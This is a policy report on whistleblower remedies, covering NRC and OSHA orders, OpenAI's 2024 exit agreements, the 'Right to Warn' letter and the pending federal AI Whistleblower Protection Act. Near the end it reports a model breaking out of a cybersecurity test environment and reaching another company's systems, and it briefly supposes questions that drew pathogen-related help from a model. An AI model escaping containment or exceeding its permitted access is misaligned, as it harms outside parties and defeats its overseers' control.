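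The order had no fixed end date and would last until the company satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the conditions that led to it. The company had a strong incentive to comply, since idle reactors earn nothing. According to *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. The NRC also imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million for the accumulated safety problems.

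Northeast Utilities hired Little Harbor Consultants as monitor. The contract barred the consultants from any further work for the company for 12 months after the order ended, so that they had no reason to write flattering reports to win future business. The NRC let one reactor restart in the summer of 1998 but kept the monitor in place. In January 1999, a little over two years after the order, the NRC's senior staff official recommended ending the oversight. Travers (1999) reported in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns and that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months. Commissioner Merrifield voted to close the order, partly because the company planned further independent audits (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999).

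This is evidence of improvement, but a few months of lower numbers are not enough to show that it lasted. Travers saw "some fragility" in the programmes. He also reported possible retaliation in the summer of 1997, when the monitor was already at work, against employees involved in a programme for motor-operated valves. The company and the monitor had both investigated, and NRC enforcement was still pending in early 1999. According to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), the company's own assessment much later was positive: an executive of Dominion Energy, Millstone's next owner, told a local newspaper's editorial board that staff did not fear speaking up.

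The NRC's order covered only Millstone, where the agency had documented the problem. It did not extend to the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which the parent group ran through another subsidiary, even though an internal company inquiry had blamed Millstone's decline partly on top management.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority, 2009: an order for three plants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, runs the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama and the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee. NRC investigators concluded that two people at Browns Ferry had suffered discrimination for raising concerns. One was a contractor who lost his post after he criticised the quality assurance organisation and questioned his manager's independence. The other was a mechanic who could no longer serve as a temporary foreman after he raised concerns about fitness-for-duty testing,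 which checks whether staff are fit to work.

TVA chose mediation before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached a final decision. The NRC's *In the Matter of U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2009) sets out the resulting agreement. The NRC issued no fine or notice of violation, and in return TVA accepted ten commitments. These applied at all three plants unless the order specified otherwise, and would remain in force if a plant was transferred to another operator.

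Most importantly, TVA committed to review any serious action against an employee or contractor before taking it. TVA had to ask whether the action complied with the employee-protection rule, and whether colleagues might see it as retaliation even if it was legitimate. If they might, TVA had to consider how to reduce the chilling effect. TVA also had to train new supervisors, brief arriving contractors on how to raise concerns, and hold two independent surveys of its safety culture by the end of 2013.

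In *TVA Nuclear's Process for Addressing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 Confirmatory Order*, Kulisek and Jacosalem (2018) reviewed these ten promises for TVA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and found that TVA had carried out five of them ineffectively or had not kept them up. Of 71 new supervisors who needed classroom training on employee protection between 2015 and 2017, 33 had taken an online course instead. TVA stopped the briefing for contractors in July 2016 and did not notice until May 2017.

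The review before dismissal failed more seriously. In 2016, TVA auditors sampled 85 actions against employees and found 20 that might have needed a plan to limit the chilling effect. TVA had not completed a plan for any of them. At Watts Bar, managers did not carry out the required reviews from November 2014 to August 2016. The NRC had marked this commitment as complete in December 2012 and closed the last of the other commitments after an inspection in December 2014.

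A complaint to the inspector general in January 2016 revealed that staff at Watts Bar had become afraid to speak up, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017). That March, the NRC concluded that operators there did not feel they could use every available channel without fear of retaliation.

TVA told the NRC that the 2009 commitments were meant to address the issues behind the original violations, not to prevent a recurrence. Kulisek and Jacosalem rejected this. The violations had come to light only at Browns Ferry, they argued, so the only reason to extend the commitments to the other plants was to prevent similar trouble there. Several commitments also had no end date. On this view, a company-wide order is meant to prevent future violations, and an employer is wrong to treat it as the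 closing of an old case.

### A second order for TVA, and a fine that failed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treated the lapse at Watts Bar as a violation of the 2009 order and again settled through mediation, without a fine. The NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2017) required a board chaired by a vice president to review every proposed suspension, dismissal for cause and involuntary redundancy. Independent auditors had to check these reviews every quarter for the first year and twice a year for the next two years. The Tennessee Valley Authority also had to make employee protection part of the annual appraisals of its nuclear vice presidents and plant managers.

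This order covered all three plants and TVA's nuclear headquarters, but some duties varied by site. Independent trainers had to teach supervisors and certain other staff at Watts Bar in person, while TVA's own lawyers could train their counterparts at the other plants. The J.P. Stevens order of 1967 had a similar structure, with the heaviest duties at the plants where the Board had found violations.

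In August 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) again accused TVA of retaliation and fined it $606,942. The case involved two former employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Fines TVA More Than $600,000 for Discrimination Violations*, 2020). TVA contested the fine. On November 3, 2021, an NRC tribunal called a licensing board ruled for TVA on three of the four alleged violations and part of the fourth. Five days later NRC staff withdrew all four and the fine (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*, 2021).

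The case failed over what counts as an act of retaliation. Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), by the law firm that represented TVA, explains that NRC staff had asked whether TVA's conduct could have dissuaded a reasonable worker from raising concerns. The board held that the conduct must instead change an employee's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". A manager's complaint about an employee does not meet that test, nor does the employer's investigation of the complaint or a reasonable period of paid leave. Any of these could still frighten colleagues into silence, so an employer can damage a safety conscious work environment without breaking the employee-protection rule.

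These proceedings establish that staff at Watts Bar came to fear retaliation and that TVA breached the 2009 order, but not that TVA retaliated again.

### Whether the wider order worked better

| Order | Where the NRC found the problem | Where the order applied | Independent checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, 1996 | Millstone | All three reactors at Millstone | Monitor on site until the NRC was satisfied | Possible retaliation in 1997, restart in 1998 |
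| TVA, 2009 | Browns Ferry | All three plants | Two surveys of safety culture | Five of ten commitments ineffective, breach at Watts Bar |
| TVA, 2017 | Watts Bar | All three plants and nuclear headquarters | Audits for three years | New retaliation case in 2020, withdrawn in 2021 |

By the NRC's own assessment, the site-limited order at Millstone achieved more than TVA's first company-wide order, but the cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of an order's scope. Millstone could not sell electricity until it had satisfied the NRC, and an outside monitor watched it throughout. TVA largely supervised itself, and its reactors did not depend on compliance in the same way.

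Comparing plants within TVA is more useful. Later in 2016, after TVA revised the review procedure, its auditors checked all three plants. Kulisek and Jacosalem report that Browns Ferry was following the procedure, Sequoyah had some lapses, and Watts Bar had not put it into practice effectively. Managers at Browns Ferry may have taken the order more seriously because the original cases arose there, although plants also differ in leadership and staffing.

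Watts Bar provides arguments for and against company-wide orders. An order limited to Browns Ferry would not have covered Watts Bar, where staff later became afraid to speak. The company-wide order did apply there but failed to prevent that fear, probably because nobody made sure that managers at Watts Bar carried out the reviews. A company-wide order probably needs an independent check at each site it covers, especially where managers regard the original violation as someone else's.

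### BNSF, 2013: changing policies across a railway

The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railway workers who report hazards, suspected violations of safety law or their own injuries at work. Several policies at BNSF Railway, a large freight railway based in Texas, treated injured workers less favourably. OSHA alleged that these policies broke the act and discouraged workers from reporting injuries, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BNSF Railway Co. signs accord with US Labor Departments OSHA*. In January 2013 BNSF signed an agreement with OSHA to change the policies.

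Under BNSF's old discipline policy, a worker who seriously broke the rules could get 36 months of probation instead of 12 if he had been injured at work in the previous five years. Under OSHA's *Accord Regarding BNSF Policies*, BNSF stopped counting injuries in this way and shortened the probation of 136 workers. It also dropped an index that gave workers points for injuries, and removed about 400 workers from a programme that had used injuries to select people for extra safety counselling and testing.

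Under the accord, BNSF also offered settlements to 36 workers who had already complained to OSHA. Each worker could accept or refuse without affecting the accord. Their case numbers come from seven of OSHA's ten regions, so the complaints were not confined to one rail yard or manager.

BNSF could still discipline a worker for breaking a rule in the incident that injured him, and discipline could still put him in the counselling programme. A manager who wanted to punish a worker for reporting an injury could look for a rule he had broken. To guard against this, the accord required BNSF to consult a senior manager and a company lawyer before disciplining a worker in connection with a reported injury. Like TVA's 2009 review, this check relied on people inside the company, and the accord appointed no outside monitor.

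BNSF denied any wrongdoing, so the agreement is not a ruling on how far OSHA's powers extend. The disputed policies already applied across the company, as the Guardsmark handbook did.

There is no known published count of complaints against BNSF before and after the accord. OSHA received 1,206 retaliation complaints from the whole rail industry between August 2007 and September 2012, and more than 60 per cent alleged punishment for reporting an injury, but these industry-wide figures can't be used to measure the accord's effect at BNSF. In June 2015 OSHA found that BNSF had retaliated against a conductor who reported a knee injury, and ordered the company to reinstate him and pay $536,063 (OSHA, *Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway must reinstate injured conductor and pay $536K*, 2015). The retaliation may have happened before the accord, so the finding is weak evidence that the new policies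 failed.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret. The accord required BNSF to publicise workers' rights, which could increase complaints even as retaliation fell. A drop in complaints could mean that managers had stopped punishing people or that workers had given up. The NRC could judge Millstone more reliably because it could compare the number of allegations with surveys of what employees were willing to report.

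### Central Transport, 2014 to 2016: hazards at sites nobody had inspected

Central Transport, which moves freight by lorry, had nearly 200 facilities in the United States and Canada. In November 2014 OSHA cited it for 14 alleged violations of safety and health standards at its terminal in Billerica, Massachusetts, and proposed $330,800 in fines. OSHA had already proposed penalties of $145,000 and $108,020 for two terminals in Illinois, according to Forkliftaction's *OSHA cites Central Transport again*. An OSHA official said managers had known of several hazards and done nothing.

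The company contested the Billerica citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that decides disputes between OSHA and employers. The Labor Department then alleged that the company was also breaking the forklift standard at other locations, and asked for an order to comply at all of them. Lawyers call this enterprise-wide abatement, which means correcting a hazard at every company site instead of only the one inspected.

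Central Transport asked the judge to strike this claim, arguing that the Occupational Safety and Health Act does not permit it. Section 10(c) of the act lets the Commission affirm, modify or vacate a citation or penalty, or direct "other appropriate relief". On a narrow reading, that phrase covers only relief connected with the citation, which concerns the place OSHA inspected. On a broad reading, it lets the Commission address the same hazard wherever the employer has it.

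On December 7, 2015, Administrative Law Judge Carol Baumerich refused to strike out the claim. According to OSHA's *Administrative court sets precedent, allowing request for enterprise-wide hazard abatement* (2015), she held that "other appropriate relief" provided a basis for the claim to go to trial for all locations with similar violations. She also refused to pause evidence-gathering about the other sites. The department still had to prove at trial that the facts justified ordering the company to fix anything at those sites.

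OSHA overstated the order's significance by calling it "precedent-setting". JD Supra's *New ALJ Decision Emboldens OSHA* points out that a single judge's ruling does not bind other judges unless the Commission has reviewed it. The law firm Haynes Boone went further in the title of its article, *Enterprise Wide Abatement Relief Upheld by Administrative Law Judge* (2016), though the article itself explains that the judge had only let OSHA argue for the relief.

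Another judge, William Coleman, had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Delta Elevator Service Corp.* (2013). OSHA had cited a lift company for three violations, and Coleman ruled that the act did not allow enterprise-wide relief. He acknowledged that earlier cases had ended with company-wide measures, but only because the parties had agreed to them. EHS Today's *Judge Rejects OSHA's "Enterprise-Wide" Relief Theory* gives two examples. The US Postal Service and a New England grocery chain each faced a claim that began at one facility, and both settled on wider terms before a judge could rule on OSHA's theory.

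An order covering uninspected sites also raises a question of due process, because an employer is entitled to know the charge against it and have a fair chance to answer. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, called the Central Transport ruling "a stunning expansion of OSHA's powers" in *Judge Says OSHA Can Seek Hazard Abatement At Worksites It Never Inspected*. It noted that the department alleged hazards at the other sites only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has yet to prove. The objection has force if an order covers terminals about which the department has no evidence, but it is weaker against Baumerich's ruling, which gave the company a trial at which to contest the department's evidence.

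In December 2016 the company settled before trial, after inspections over several years had found defective forklifts in at least 11 terminals in nine states, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Central Transport agrees to enhanced safety measures at over 100 freight terminals*. The company agreed to withdraw unsafe forklifts from 106 terminals in 26 states and to hire an independent monitor, as ISHN's *Putting the brakes on unsafe conditions wherever we find them* reports. The penalty was $165,400, half what OSHA had first proposed for Billerica, according to Business Insurance's *Firm pays $165,400 to settle OSHA forklift hazard citations*.

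The settlement text published by OSHA describes these measures as "corporate-wide" but confines them to sites under federal OSHA. Many states run their own workplace safety agencies, so terminals there fell outside the agreement. JD Supra's *OSHRC Law Judge Orders Trial* reports that the company had put its total at about 170 US centres. Even a remedy that an employer accepts for its whole business can therefore be limited to the sites within the agency's jurisdiction.

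Because the case settled, it produced no decision on whether the Commission can impose enterprise-wide abatement on an unwilling employer. The Baumerich and Coleman rulings contradict each other, and neither binds other judges. From April 2023 into 2025, the Commission had too few members to decide appeals, so it could not have resolved the disagreement. The doctrine's standing in 2026 is uncertain, and the 2015 order is not settled law.

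Fear of retaliation is also harder to prove than a defective forklift. An inspector can check the forklifts at each terminal for defects, but when nobody at an office has complained, fear may be the reason. An agency would need other evidence there, such as a written policy, a staff survey or the involvement of the same senior managers.

The parallel with AI is closer in the legal wording than in the facts. Section 11(c) of the same act allows a court to order "all appropriate relief" for a worker who suffered retaliation, and the pending federal AI bill contains similarly open wording. A lawyer for an AI employee could cite the 2015 order to argue that such words do not confine a remedy to one site, and the employer's lawyer would cite *Delta Elevator* in response.

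## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. These agreements restrained employees before they spoke, whereas most employers in the older labour, nuclear and rail cases punished workers afterwards. Journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, and by August the federal securities regulator, the SEC, had received a complaint and a senator was questioning the company.

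### How the exit agreements worked

Start-ups often pay staff largely in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares cheaply. Equity "vests" in stages as an employee works, and she normally thinks of vested equity as already hers. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in 2024, so a few years' vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI's letter to departing staff required anyone with vested equity units to sign a release of claims, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release also contained a non-disparagement agreement and a secrecy clause. According to the first press report on the agreement, from May 17, 2024, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Someone who signed and later broke the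 agreement could also lose their equity.

Companies usually offer severance pay in exchange for such a promise. According to documents that former employees gave to Vox, the news site that broke the story, OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

In practice, the deadline could also be shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the release expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and another asked for two, but company representatives pushed back and warned one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". California law requires an employer to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement. A seven-day deadline normally just meets that minimum, but it leaves little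 time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings.

After one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and said instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. Without access to one, he would still own his equity but might be unable to sell it for years. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

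The governing documents of the holding company for OpenAI employees' equity, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on April 10, 2023, gave the company absolute discretion over who could join a tender offer and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which has the same date, has a notice on its cover that the duty to OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial AI takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A person close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put this mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against departing critics.

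### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he urged Altman to put more time and money into safety, and in April 2024 he resigned, telling his team that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives nearly $2 million. The equity made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to the commentary *OpenAI Exodus*. If that share and the lowest figure are correct, the family had about $300,000 in other assets. Refusing to sign the exit agreement left him free to criticise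 OpenAI, but an earlier confidentiality agreement still prevented him from publishing everything he knew.

Vox found that most former employees gave in to the pressure. A worker with less conviction, or with a mortgage and no other savings, could hardly be expected to make Kokotajlo's choice.

Altman apologised on May 18, the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. On May 22, Vox published a separation letter signed by Kwon, the secrecy agreement signed by chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, and holding company papers signed by Altman. The signatures do not prove that the executives read every clause, but they do show that the terms had gone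 through the company's leadership and not just its personnel department.

On May 23 OpenAI told its former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". The promise therefore covered people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees from the clauses. The release did not cover people whose agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

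| Subject | Under the exit documents | After May 23, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | OpenAI could cancel it if the employee did not sign | OpenAI promised not to cancel it |
| Criticism of OpenAI | Forbidden for life | Allowed, unless the promise was mutual |
| Sale of equity | OpenAI decided who could join a tender offer | OpenAI expected to keep letting former staff sell, but made no firm commitment |
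| Confidential information | Secret | No general release |

No court or agency had ruled on the agreements. OpenAI acted because of the press coverage, so nobody outside the company was responsible for checking that every former employee received the message or that the new paperwork was better.

### The four principles of the open letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven listed OpenAI as a current or former employer. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there after leaving Anthropic. The New York Times, however, counted nine OpenAI insiders. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous; Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed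 the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They considered ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

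An example emerged a few weeks later, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's self-imposed launch date. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cited the report in a letter to Altman. No American law specified how much testing a model needed before launch, so a tester who complained about the rush would have struggled to name a violation. The signatories were right about California law, under which most of them would have had to sue, but their claim was too broad for New York.

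They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
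3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped its standard non-disparagement clause, so in the first principle the signatories were mainly asking other companies to do the same and OpenAI not to reinstate it. On the second, an OpenAI spokesperson said staff already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A company-run hotline would meet only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted reports to reach regulators and independent experts.

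That month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed, gave an account that suggests why they wanted anonymity even for reports to the board. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said he had written a memo criticising the company's security and sent it to board members after a serious incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him over an alleged leak that contained nothing confidential. This is his side of the dispute, and no tribunal is known to have tested it.

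### The case against public disclosure

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it would allow employees to publish confidential material. A developer spends heavily on its training methods, and a rival could then learn them for free from a newspaper. The employee may not be able to judge which details are commercially valuable, and the company cannot make them secret again once they are published.

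Publication can also increase the danger a researcher is warning about. Suppose the researcher in the earlier pathogen example publishes the questions that got a model to give useful answers. This shows that her warning is true, but it also shows other people how to get the same help. If she gives the questions to a government laboratory instead, it can confirm the problem without spreading them.

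An employee who raises a warning may be wrong. She may, for example, see one team's test results and not know that another team has fixed the fault. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Readers could not tell who was right, because the evidence was inside the two companies. A false alarm can harm the company and its staff, and can make the public less willing to believe the next warning.

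The signatories accepted part of this case. They agreed that a report should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, if an adequate one exists. They wrote that employees should remain free to go to the public until their company provides such a process, which gives the company a reason to create one. The process also deals indirectly with mistaken alarms, since experts can check a claim before the public hears it.

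The order of steps depends on whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed", but the letter contains no test for either. If a board investigated a concern carefully and decided to launch anyway, the employee could call that a failure, and the company could call it a decision she dislikes. The signatories also wanted regulators to receive reports, although no American agency then had the power to stop a dangerous model from launching. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group without charge, defended the broader freedom by arguing that employees are a line of defence, which is lost if they cannot speak without retribution. That is a strong argument for protecting reports to a competent outside body, but a weaker one for publishing technical details, especially where a general warning would do.

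### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the complaint of July 2024

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, applied directly to the wording of OpenAI's contracts. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

A company can break the rule without retaliating against anyone, and even if no one has made a report. In 2015 the SEC brought its first case of this kind against KBR, an engineering company that had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had silenced, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. The rule also applies to unlisted companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held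 energy company, over its separation agreements.

The Washington Post (2024) revealed in July that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC and followed up with a seven-page letter to its chair, dated July 1. The letter's main allegations were that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that they had to keep the agreements secret, and that they had to give up the financial rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. Their law firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act and a criminal ban on retaliating against people who give information to law enforcement, as Whistleblower Network News reported. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement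 terms.

Removing the terms did not necessarily spare OpenAI a penalty, since the SEC had penalised KBR even though it agreed to fix its contracts. Grassley, whose office gave the letter to the press, said OpenAI's practices appeared to cast "a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On August 1 he asked Altman for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them.

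As of October 2026, the SEC is not known to have charged OpenAI, settled with it or published a finding against it over these agreements. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and need not announce that it has closed one, so it may have rejected or dropped the complaint, or may still be looking into it.

Even a full victory would not have protected reports of dangers that break no law. A company can also comply with the rule by adding a sentence that permits reports to the SEC, while still forbidding former staff to criticise it in public.

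### An agreement that followed people out of the door

The exit agreements were standard paperwork, like the Guardsmark handbook, so the threat did not depend on an employee's office or how tolerant their manager was. One representative told an employee that the condition on equity was "true for everyone".

Many of the former employees affected, though, had moved to other organisations. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, tried to identify people in AI policy and safety testing whom the agreement might still restrict. According to the post, Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI had recently released her, while several others said they had never signed. An evaluator under such a clause could face a penalty for publishing criticism of her former employer's model. The agreements could therefore also harm the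 independent organisations that the public relies on for a second opinion.

Posting notices in every OpenAI office would not be enough to remedy this kind of harm, because former employees would not see them. The remedy has to reach the people who signed the agreements. KBR had to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011, and OpenAI sent its May 2024 memo to former employees individually. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI corrected every improper agreement it had used, wherever the signatory now worked.

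Contracts at the start of employment can have a similarly wide effect. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* sends whistleblowing and retaliation disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Federal law exempts Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims from such agreements, but many state-law claims have no clear exemption. An arbitrator normally decides one person's case and publishes nothing, so colleagues may never learn that the company retaliated, and an order protecting all of them is less likely.

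### SB 1047 and its veto

That summer, California nearly closed the gap in protection for employees who warn of dangers that break no law. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Legislators passed it at the end of August 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate such risks, while Kokotajlo and his fellow signatory William Saunders wrote in support of it.

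The bill's whistleblower clauses prohibited developers from stopping employees from giving information to the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, including through terms of employment, and from retaliating against employees who did so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An employee reporting such a risk did not need to identify a breach of law. Contractors and unpaid advisers counted as employees if they worked on assessing or managing these risks.

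The bill would also have required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and post notices of employees' rights in their workplaces. An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction, but the bill did not specify whether the injunction could protect colleagues at other sites. The bill also did not protect public disclosures, which the open letter's signatories had wanted as a last resort.

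Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, even if no one used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the whistleblower clauses in his veto message, but a governor cannot sign only part of an ordinary bill, so they failed with the rest.

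## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in 2025 and still pending

Less than eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, senators proposed a federal whistleblower law for people who work with AI. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had questioned Altman about OpenAI's contracts, introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. The American Institute of Physics lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill in its *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

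The Senate bill deals only with retaliation and, unlike SB 1047, imposes no safety duties on developers. It would apply in every state, so a worker's protection would depend less on whether her office was in San Francisco or New York. Neither chamber is known to have passed it by the start of December 2026.

### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. For example, an engineer could report, before any theft occurs, that forty contractors share one password to the server holding a new model's weights. Anyone who obtained the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model.

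The technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so poor security around a two-year-old model probably would not count. The definition also requires that a "person" could acquire the technology. A model breaking out of its test environment does not obviously meet that requirement, so a worker who foresaw such an escape would do better to rely on the second subject.

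That subject is an "AI violation", which can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the employer has broken no law. A breach of state law alone does not qualify, so someone reporting a breach of California's SB 53 would also have to point to a federal violation or such a danger.

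The second meaning would help the researcher in the earlier pathogen example because she would not have to name a law that the launch would break. She would need only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

The wording could still cause trouble for an employee who reports early. Suppose she tells her supervisor about her test results the day she gets them, and he dismisses her the next morning. The company could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond to the danger when she spoke, so there was no AI violation to report. She could answer that the bill protects information "regarding" a violation, which might include the first warning of the danger. A court might well agree with her, but New York's section 740 avoids the argument because it covers an employer's activity that poses the danger, not only a failure to deal with it.

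Courts have some experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which also appears in the law protecting federal civil servants. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many of their cases, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the standard suits AI because courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

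They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresees that a model will break out of a cybersecurity test and reach another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Her warning would be specific if she had found the flaw in the test environment, but probably not if she only thought models were becoming too good at hacking. The pathogen researcher's case is somewhere in between, because she has test results but the harm depends on what an unknown person later does with the model.

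### Who could report, and to whom

S. 1792 covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, and sets no minimum for size or computing power. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model would therefore be covered, as would the company that built it.

The bill could still leave out some people who test models. A freelance red-teamer whom the developer pays directly has a clear claim. But if she works for a testing firm and the developer has her removed from the project, the developer may not count as her employer. Unpaid advisers, some of whom SB 1047 would have protected, have no clear protection under the bill.

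| Recipient of the report | Does S. 1792 list this recipient? |
|---|---|
| A supervisor | Yes |
| Someone else working for the employer with power to investigate or act | Yes |
| The US Attorney General, a regulator or a law enforcement agency | Yes |
| A member or committee of Congress | Yes |
| An outside member of the company's board | Unclear, as she may not be "working for the employer" |
| An independent technical expert | No |
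| A journalist or the public | No |

The bill would let a worker go first to any of the listed recipients. New York normally requires her to tell her supervisor before a public body, but the bill would not. She would also be protected if she raised the concern only inside the company, whereas Paul Somers lost protection under Dodd-Frank for doing so. But the bill would not provide the independent expert body that the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted, or protect publication as a last resort.

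The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, which could matter when the evidence is a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, so an employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore does not protect it. Congress could remove this doubt by extending the Defend Trade Secrets Act's protection to everything reportable under the bill.

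### From a complaint to a jury trial

A worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor under the aviation procedure in section 42121(b), which uses a contributing-factor test. If the Secretary had issued no final decision after 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal district court, where either side could have a jury trial. Sarbanes-Oxley uses almost the same sequence.

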